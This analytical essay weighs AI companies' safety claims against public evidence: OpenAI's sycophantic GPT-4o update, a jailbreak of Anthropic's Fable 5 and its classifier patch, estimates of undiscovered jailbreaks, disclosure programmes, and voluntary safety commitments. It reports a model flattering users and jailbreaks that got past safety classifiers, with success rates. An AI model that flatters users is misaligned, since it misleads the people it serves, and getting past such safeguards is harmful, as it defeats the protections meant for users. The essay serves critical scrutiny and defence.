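Earlier research had found that training on human preferences could increase sycophancy, but not consistently. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined a preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Preference models learn from people's choices to predict which answers they will prefer. This one sometimes scored sycophantic answers above more truthful ones, but optimising for its scores increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports that training for high scores from a different reward model increased sycophancy only slightly. OpenAI's explanation was therefore plausible but needed evidence from the particular update. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and did not publish results from removing each change in turn.

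### What the feedback button showed this time

People often infer from a feedback button that users can send reports, that somebody reads them, that the reports change the product, and that the changes are improvements, though the button might show only some of these.

Any user could see that ChatGPT accepted ratings, but it was much harder to tell whether anyone read them. OpenAI said it had monitored user feedback over the weekend, but outsiders saw Altman responding to a public outcry on social media, which would have happened without a rating button. A rating can also affect the model without any employee reading the conversation, since it can go straight into the training data.

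The ratings changed the product, but outsiders know this only because OpenAI told them. Its *Model Release Notes* for 25 April listed better timing in saving memories and better problem-solving in science and mathematics. OpenAI later conceded that it had said too little about the changes in the notes.

The new version was clearly worse, and outsiders could see this because its flattery was so blatant. If the flattery had been slightly subtler, users might have gone on approving of the new version for months. ChatGPT would probably have been safer if OpenAI had not used the thumbs-up data, even though people tend to think better of a company that acts on feedback than of one that ignores it.

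A company can use complaints more safely as test questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes taking conversations that users flagged for factual errors and checking how often a new model makes errors on them. A separate model with web access grades the answers, so pleasing the user does not improve the new model's score. This test still misses mistakes that nobody noticed, and people are unlikely to report flattery that they believed.

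### The reversal and the explanation as evidence

OpenAI deserves some credit for withdrawing the update quickly, but a company that cared only about its image would have done the same, since its most vocal users were mocking the product in public.

The reversal also achieved less than it seemed to. OpenAI restored the late-March version, which it described as having "more balanced behavior". But Altman's admission had covered "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was one of these. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding, which OpenAI did not want to do. Both explanations focus on the April update and leave the March one largely unexamined. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford group on trustworthy AI, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies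 develop and train models.

The second explanation is better evidence of candour than the reversal. In it, OpenAI admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy and had released the update despite its testers' doubts. If, say, 40% of candid companies and 10% of evasive ones would publish such facts about themselves, the likelihood ratio is 4. Willison (2025), who had called the first explanation "relatively thin", compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, respected the company's decision to state the missing test so plainly.

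The same admissions are also evidence against OpenAI's competence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022. A reader of the second explanation can reasonably conclude that OpenAI is more honest, but worse at checking its models, than they had thought.

OpenAI's account of the fault may have understated what its staff knew. The company wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy before the release. Both statements could be literally true if a Slack discussion did not count as a flag in the formal review, and OpenAI did acknowledge that staff had discussed the risk "for a while". Still, its account suggests that it overruled testers who had only a vague feeling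 that something was wrong. Overruling a team that has correctly identified the fault is a more serious mistake. Outsiders learned of the channel seven months later, and only because employees talked to reporters.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former technology officials from US agencies, found in July that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It asked who had approved the release, what score would have stopped it, and how OpenAI had told users about the replies they had received. OpenAI did not answer these questions in either of its explanations.

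### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and there is good evidence that it did so for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). In early tests with real users, the rate of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

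But OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 against a sycophancy score. If the training and the test used the same signs of flattery, the model could have learned to avoid those signs while flattering people in other ways. *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the worry that such training makes flattery subtler and harder to notice, though it accepts that the training brought a large improvement in the short term. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, outside researchers found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at handling mental health problems, which is encouraging but isn't a direct test of flattery.

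Later reports are less helpful. The May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant has no section on sycophancy, and neither does OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August 2026 ChatGPT update. Both cover emotional reliance, a related problem. OpenAI had promised only to run sycophancy tests, so it can leave out the results without breaking that promise. But the company clearly had such a test in 2025, and it has no obvious security reason for omitting the score.

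OpenAI's promise to communicate better is the easiest to check. The company said it would announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and explain the known limitations of each incremental update. It did both for a voice update in June 2025, warning of lower audio quality and occasional unintended sounds. Its notes on the Instant models between February and May 2026 include some very small changes, such as fewer teasing phrases at the end of answers. They describe improvements and, in one case, a feature being removed, but list no known limitations. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that one model spends thinking; it also accidentally shortened another setting. Both changes are in a release note dated 4 February.

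OpenAI did not promise to stop rewarding its models for users' approval. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* criticised the company for this omission at the time, and the commercial pressure has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

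The most important promise was to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Outsiders can't see which releases OpenAI blocked, but the August 2026 card describes one that it allowed. In simulated conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI had deliberately made difficult, 90.1% of the new model's messages complied with OpenAI's safety policies, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the version it replaced. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in tests with real users, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

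Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI checked for harmful responses as well as popularity in its tests with real users. The new model also still scored higher than the original GPT-5.5 Instant had, and the company published the drop. But it again gave more weight to a reassuring result from users than to a warning from its own tests. It did not say how many conversations about self-harm the user tests had included, so outsiders cannot tell whether those tests were large enough to detect the problem.

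## Jailbreak repairs: what the speed of a patch shows

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the public version of Mythos 5, a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the best human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted organisations. It added classifiers to Fable 5, which are smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous cybersecurity requests and block them. Three days after the release, the US government cited an alleged jailbreak and ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

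### What each side could show

*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amazon called officials on 11 June about its researchers' report that they had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called. According to White House adviser David Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and he refused (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat. The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic was warned earlier.

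That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, one that unlocks a specific behaviour and little else. But it also said Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. So the complaint covered only what the government had provided, and Anthropic had more information than that.

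Few outsiders have read the report. One is Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and that the model's help was ordinary defensive work. Willison (2026) quotes an *Atlantic* article in which she says that Anthropic isn't paying her, but Anthropic did choose her to read the report.

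Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) adds that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company says all eight other models it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't already get from other models. But the statement of 12 June had mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws, which made the finding sound milder than it was.

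The government showed the public even less. Dawn reports that the order cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He did not describe the evaluation's findings.

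### The repair, and who vouched for it

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were, in Anthropic's words, "extraordinarily strong". Because this praise also covers the old safeguards, which the government had just forced offline, it is poor evidence that the repair was decisive.

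The lifting of the order is somewhat better evidence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The administration was also on bad terms with Anthropic and had no wish to flatter it. But officials could have wanted to lift the order even if the repair was mediocre. More than 80 security executives and experts had publicly asked them to reverse it. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on protocols for its models and to report malicious activity, and that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

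Moussouris had warned that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she says this is what happened. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, but doesn't say by how much. A classifier that blocked every request would stop the technique 100% of the time, so the "over 99%" figure means little without the rate of false alarms.

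### What "fast" leaves out

Anthropic wrote that it "moved quickly", and people said much the same about OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT in 2022 and its reversal of the GPT-4o update. Speed is only one of five quantities that matter.

| Quantity | What it measures | What outsiders learned about Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to discovery | From release until somebody finds the fault | Amazon told officials two days after release |
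| Time to repair | From the first report to a working fix | At most 18 days from the order; Anthropic gave no date for the fix |
| Coverage | Whether the fix stops related attacks too | Anthropic gave a figure only for the reported technique |
| Durability | Whether the fix still works months later | Too early to tell when access returned |
| Remaining faults | How many faults nobody has reported | Unknown |

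Even the time to repair is hard to interpret. If Sacks is right, Anthropic first declined to make the repair because it thought the finding was minor. The 18 days would then include an argument over whether anything needed fixing, and then a negotiation, as well as the engineering. A company can also be slow because it is testing a fix properly.

How long a patch lasts depends on the developer as well as on attackers. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Users had good reason to want that, but any such loosening could make a patched jailbreak work again, so someone has to retest the old attacks.

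### Penetrate and patch

Since the 1970s, security engineers have criticised reliance on repairs, which they call "penetrate and patch". Testers break into a system, developers close the hole they used, and the cycle repeats with the next break-in. Each round removes one known fault, but a hasty repair may add another, and the design that let the fault in stays the same. Because an attacker needs only one hole, the defender has to close them all. The critics wanted a system's security to rest on a part small and simple enough to check completely.

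Nobody knows how to build a language model that can't be jailbroken. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that models learn from examples where to draw the line between answering and refusing, so the line is always approximate and attackers can exploit the errors. A developer can still limit what a successful attacker gains, for instance by giving only vetted users access to the most dangerous abilities.

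OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes something very close to penetrate and patch. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested the safeguards in several rounds. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that expectation, because the card also says that OpenAI had dealt with every finding from four private testing firms before launch, which on its own would reassure readers far too much.

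### Estimating the faults nobody has found

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the number of faults in software.

Suppose two teams test a model independently. The first finds 20 faults and the second finds 25, of which 5 were also on the first team's list. The first team therefore found 5/25, or 20%, of the second team's faults. If it found the same share of all the faults, its 20 are 20% of the total:

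estimated total = 20 × 25 / 5 = 100

Together the teams know of 20 + 25 − 5 = 40 faults, which leaves about 60 unknown. If the developer repairs all 40 in an afternoon, its patch record will be perfect, but more than half of the faults will remain.

The estimate assumes that finding a fault doesn't make the other team any more likely to find it. Teams that search alike break this assumption. Suppose that 40 of the 100 faults yield to a popular method that both teams use, and 60 yield only to a method that neither has thought of. The teams still find 20 and 25, but all from the same 40, so they should have about 12.5 in common. The estimate is then 20 × 25 / 12.5 = 40. The teams have correctly counted the faults that their shared method can reach and missed the other 60 entirely. (Teams that deliberately divide the work have the opposite problem. They find few of the same faults, and the estimate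 comes out too high.)

Small overlaps also make the estimate unstable. With 3 faults in common instead of 5, it would be 167, and with 8 it would be about 63. Jailbreaks are also hard to count, because testers must first agree on whether two similar prompts exploit one fault or two.

OpenAI could publish a rough version of this calculation without revealing any attack, by reporting the number of jailbreaks each outside team found and the number that more than one team found. The answer is best treated as a minimum, because the private testers probably searched in similar ways. OpenAI gave them the same view of its safeguards' inner workings, and many had worked with the company through several launches.

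### Rapid response as a defence

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Anthropic, made the early research case for relying on repairs. They argued that because every defence so far had failed, developers should watch for new jailbreaks and learn to block whole classes of them from a few examples.

The researchers tested the idea with six known jailbreak strategies on three language models, each with a filter that screened incoming requests. Each defence saw a few successful attacks of each kind. Another model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful goals, and the defence learned from those. The researchers compared five such defences. They measured how often new attacks of the same kind succeeded, how often altered versions succeeded, and how often the system refused harmless requests from real users.

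The best method was to retrain the filter. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average and of altered versions by 93.6%, with very little increase in refusals of harmless requests. The second figure matters more because it measures how well the repair covers variations on the original strategies.

A 93.6% cut in an attack's success rate can still leave a patient attacker with a good chance of success. If an attack used to work half the time, it now works 3.2% of the time, and someone who can make 20 independent attempts has about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, whereas real attackers can study the repaired filter and adapt to it. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which may be the hardest part of the job.

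### How well safeguards have held since

Safeguards have improved. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) says that UK AISI could bypass every system it had tested by December 2025, but that the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. In January 2026, CNAS notes, 1,700 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak for an Anthropic defence. The next month, UK AISI developed a stronger automated attack. In April, UK AISI broke OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, and The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying OpenAI's final repair. A system that has resisted attacks for a long time can still fail as soon as someone invents a better method, as in the example with 60 unreachable faults.

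Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the company expected Fable 5's classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". UK AISI got answers to single harmful cyber questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a long one. Anthropic hadn't said what would count as failure. If one harmful answer is enough, the safeguards failed within hours, but if only a complete attack counts, they survived the test. UK AISI also warned against using these times to compare models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test in a short time.

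Two other sets of figures help to separate old attacks from new ones. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) counts how many jailbreaks already known to the security company 0DIN worked on each Anthropic model. The number fell from 130 for Opus 4.7 to 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The shutdown cut short 0DIN's testing of Fable 5, so 11 is a minimum. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in the subject. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested automated attacks with 7,826 harmful goals. It reports that fixed disguises almost never worked any more, but the strongest of the attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded for 11.5% of the goals with Opus 4.8 and 6.1% with Fable 5. AI models judged those successes by majority vote. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak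 Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), raised the requirement to agreement by four of five judges.

Developers have become good at blocking attacks they have already seen, as Peng and colleagues hoped, but they are less good at stopping an attacker who adapts, which critics of "penetrate and patch" would have expected.

### When a fast repair is enough

If no defence is perfect, noticing failures and repairing them quickly is part of competence. Suppose one developer's safeguards fail ten times a year and it repairs each failure in a day, while another's fail twice a year and each repair takes 30 days. Attackers can exploit the first model for ten days a year and the second for 60. For harms that build up with time, such as fraud or routine hacking, the first developer is safer even though its safeguards are weaker.

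This is roughly Anthropic's defence of its approach to Fable 5. It aims to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, spot them through monitoring and then shut them down. To help with this, it keeps customers' data for 30 days, although it says the policy hurts it with customers. That makes its promise to look for jailbreaks more believable, since a company that didn't plan to look would have less reason to annoy its customers.

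The argument fails if a single success does irreversible harm. Once someone has copied working instructions for a pathogen, no patch can take them back. The number of breaks then matters more than the speed of repair, and the developer with ten breaks a year gives attackers five times as many chances as the developer with two. The argument also fails if the developer can't update every copy of the model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the unrepaired version.

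Patch speed is also a poor measure when a fault goes unreported. Suppose a criminal uses a jailbreak for 90 days before a researcher finds and reports it, and the company fixes it the next day. The company can truthfully announce a one-day repair, even though the criminal was able to use the jailbreak for 91 days. Developers can also miss faults they introduced themselves, as Anthropic did with a safeguard gap that it found late.

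### Who gets to report a jailbreak

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how hard it can be to report a jailbreak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google points people to its products' feedback tools, including a thumbs-down button, but these give researchers no way to explain the method and no sign that anyone will act.

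OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that involve biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Researchers must first win a place on the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades their work by criteria they cannot see. Anthropic's agreement covers even faults that it has already fixed. The company's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit without signing an agreement, publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic, and warn other developers. It doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened it because of the government's pressure over Fable 5, not because cyber jailbreaks are the more dangerous kind. (Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and so has an interest in how companies treat testers, but also first-hand knowledge of it.)

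These differences can make a careless company's record look better than a careful one's. A developer with an open reporting channel might receive 50 reports in a year and fix 45 of them within a week. One that is hard to reach might receive two and fix both the same day. The second has a faster average and no unfixed reports, because most of the people who broke its model gave up trying to report it, sold what they had found or posted it online.

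The company also decides which reports count. After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, that runs from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets an overall 0, whatever its other scores. Going by Anthropic's own account, the Amazon finding would presumably get a 0. The rule is reasonable because an attacker gains nothing from jailbreaking a model to get what is freely available elsewhere. But the developer has an incentive to grade low, and outsiders can't check the grade without seeing the jailbreak. Critical is the top level of the scale, so Anthropic's later statement that it had "not found evidence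 of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1 doesn't rule out jailbreaks at lower levels.

CNAS wants the government to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the attacks and judge their severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center. Since 1988, that center has taken reports of software flaws, arranged repairs with the companies affected and published advisories afterwards. The proposed clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the repairs took. If it also recorded which jailbreaks more than one team had reported, that overlap could be used to estimate how many had not yet been found.

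## Pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026: scoring promises from public evidence

Outsiders can read a company's promise and look for signs that the company kept it, even though they can't count the jailbreaks that nobody has reported. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

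Two of the commitments concern product safety. Companies would pay for red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its dangerous behaviour, and would share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. Two more concern security. Companies would guard model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. The last four concern public trust and cover ways to mark AI-generated content, public reports on models' abilities and safety, research on harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

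The wording of the 2023 commitments left companies considerable room. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits the July commitments that mention particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, these promises would never apply to a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader, however many models it released. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) adds that companies intended the promises to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, but it doesn't specify who decides when that has happened.

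### From promise to score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, for a total of 480 judgments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%, or four indicators. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Membership itself may have helped, since one indicator concerns a forum or mechanism for sharing information.

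At least one company got full marks on six of the eight commitments. Companies scored lowest by far on the security of model weights, averaging 17%.

One of the three indicators in that area is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who might steal the weights. To score it, the researchers gathered each company's reports, research papers, model cards and policies. They also asked an AI search tool what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and checked the pages it linked to. A company got 1 if its own published documents showed that it had kept this part of the promise, and 0 otherwise.

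Meta and ten other companies, including Apple, IBM and Nvidia, scored 0 on all three indicators for weight security. The average score was 17%, or about 8 of 48 possible points. The other five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must therefore have earned about 8 of the 15 points available to them, so even they documented only about half of what they had promised.

### What a zero can mean

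Meta may have scored 0 because it has done nothing about insider threats, or because it has a good programme that it prefers not to discuss, since a description could help a disloyal employee evade it. It may also have described a programme somewhere the researchers didn't look. Wang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of documents, but they note that companies take down old pages and bury important ones several layers deep. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score.

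Some zeros reflect a promise that didn't suit the company. Several signatories largely don't develop models, so they have few weights to guard.

A score of 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks. It means that a company described its practices convincingly enough, but nobody checked whether the description was accurate.

The more often companies that kept a promise still score 0, the less a 0 should lower a reader's confidence that the promise was kept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of companies with an insider-threat programme publish proof of it, and that researchers find the proof 90% of the time. Then 73% of companies with a programme still score 0. If 98% of companies without a programme score 0, the likelihood ratio is 73/98, or about 0.74, and a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that a company had a programme should lower that estimate only to about 43%.

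A company that kept a promise to publish its safety test results must have published something. If researchers miss such a publication 5% of the time, and 98% of companies that broke the promise score 0, the ratio is about 0.05. After seeing a 0, the same reader should be only about 5% confident that the company kept its word.

### Should silence count against the company?

The companies could fairly object to the whole method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, was a promise to publish, while the others were promises to act. A company may also lack the right to disclose some of its actions, such as sharing information with a government in confidence. And a scoring system based on documents favours companies with large communications departments, although having one is weak evidence that a company is safer.

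Wang and colleagues reply that the companies made these promises publicly and with ceremony, and had spoken in favour of transparency. They also argue that most companies could reveal more without harming their security, finances or reputation. For example, a company could confirm that it has an insider-threat programme, and name the executive in charge, without explaining how it detects threats.

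The economics of disclosure supports them here. A company knows whether it has an insider-threat programme, so the main innocent explanation for its silence is the burden of disclosure. Simply confirming that the programme exists would impose almost no burden.

Silence should count as a broken promise on the commitment to report publicly. On the other seven commitments, silence shows that a company has not publicly reported what it did, but it is only modest evidence that the company did nothing. The average of 53% is therefore a better measure of the share of promises that companies documented than of the share they kept.

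The White House could have avoided much of this uncertainty, but it set up no way to monitor the commitments or report progress to the public. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, listing what they did for each one. They also want to know whether a company changed anything because of its promise, since a company can score well by describing what it was already doing.

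### What safety frameworks commit companies to

Safety frameworks are a newer and more detailed set of promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave a reason and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores.

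Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A hypothetical company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, a figure called the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
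| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can borrow governance methods from other industries, whereas nobody has settled how to analyse some AI risks. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

The scores depend on a demanding standard that one of the study's authors helped develop. They also cover only what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires. But the study's criticisms of the wording don't depend on the percentages. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. If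 a company says it may consider a pause, outsiders can't show that it broke its word, because it can always say it considered one.

Companies also rewrite their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from a retreat without a change log that lists what each version altered and why.

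A company might promise in its framework to test for dangerous capabilities every three months, then change this to every six months in a later version. It may have replaced a quick test with a better one that takes longer, or it may have found that testing delayed its releases. The new text would be the same either way. A reader who didn't save the old version may not notice the change.

*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Here & Now, July 2026) reported that a third-party review found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

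### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's best-known retreat from a safety commitment was public. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready for them. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors didn't pause.

Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, the world could be less safe. It also argued that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest protections without help from governments or the rest of the industry. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do, and adds regular risk reports.

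On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from people ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. The signatures show how widely people distrust the company, but they add no evidence about its safeguards.

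Anthropic's main argument is serious. If three developers are equally advanced and the most careful one stops, the other two will probably reach the dangerous capability anyway, and the careful one will have less influence over what happens next. It is also more honest for a company to withdraw a promise it no longer intends to keep than to leave it on its website.

But competition was an obvious possibility in 2023, and a promise to pause unilaterally is of little use if it lapses whenever competitors keep going. If Anthropic hoped others would adopt the same rule, its policy should have said what would happen if they didn't. Tying one company's caution to another's is also dangerous, because each company could lower its standards and truthfully say that it was only responding to the rest. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors,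 which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

The episode should also lead outsiders to give such promises less credit when companies make them. Suppose a pause would cost a company $10 billion, and there is a 20% chance that it will have to pause. The promise then has an expected cost of $2 billion for a company that means to keep it, while a company that plans to cancel it risks only some bad publicity. A good costly signal should do the reverse and cost the careless company more. A promise that a company can cancel freely is therefore weak evidence of its sincerity.

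Outsiders would also have struggled to show that Anthropic had broken the old promise while it was in force. The pause depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, and Anthropic judged that from mostly private evidence. The withdrawal was much easier to see because Anthropic announced it and gave reasons. The commitment clearly became weaker, so the only open question is whether those reasons were good enough.

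### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology leaders signed a new set of voluntary promises. Trump published them as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, call the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

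The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but are not among the six.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the accord's two-page text. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

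Trump called the accord "morally binding", but, as Duball notes, no one announced a way to enforce it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) adds that the companies were already doing some of what the accord covers or had promised to do it. It also quotes two University of Southern California researchers: Shri Narayanan, who thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, and Robin Jia, who was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered.

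The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, a step that Semafor said "adds heft to the agreement" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines, and the table below compares them with what an outsider could find out.

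| Promise | Deadline | Could an outsider find it broken? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Hardly, since a company could give an existing team the job |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Only if the company is expected to name the auditor |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Yes, because a missing announcement is visible |
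| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Not unless the company publishes them |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | No, because a company that only had to aim can miss |

The auditor matters most for safety, but a company can meet the deadline just by signing a contract on 31 December. As Stan points out, there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The contract could cover one minor model and forbid the auditor to publish anything. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" in which the controls are supposed to monitor models' behavior, and that companies have no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice.

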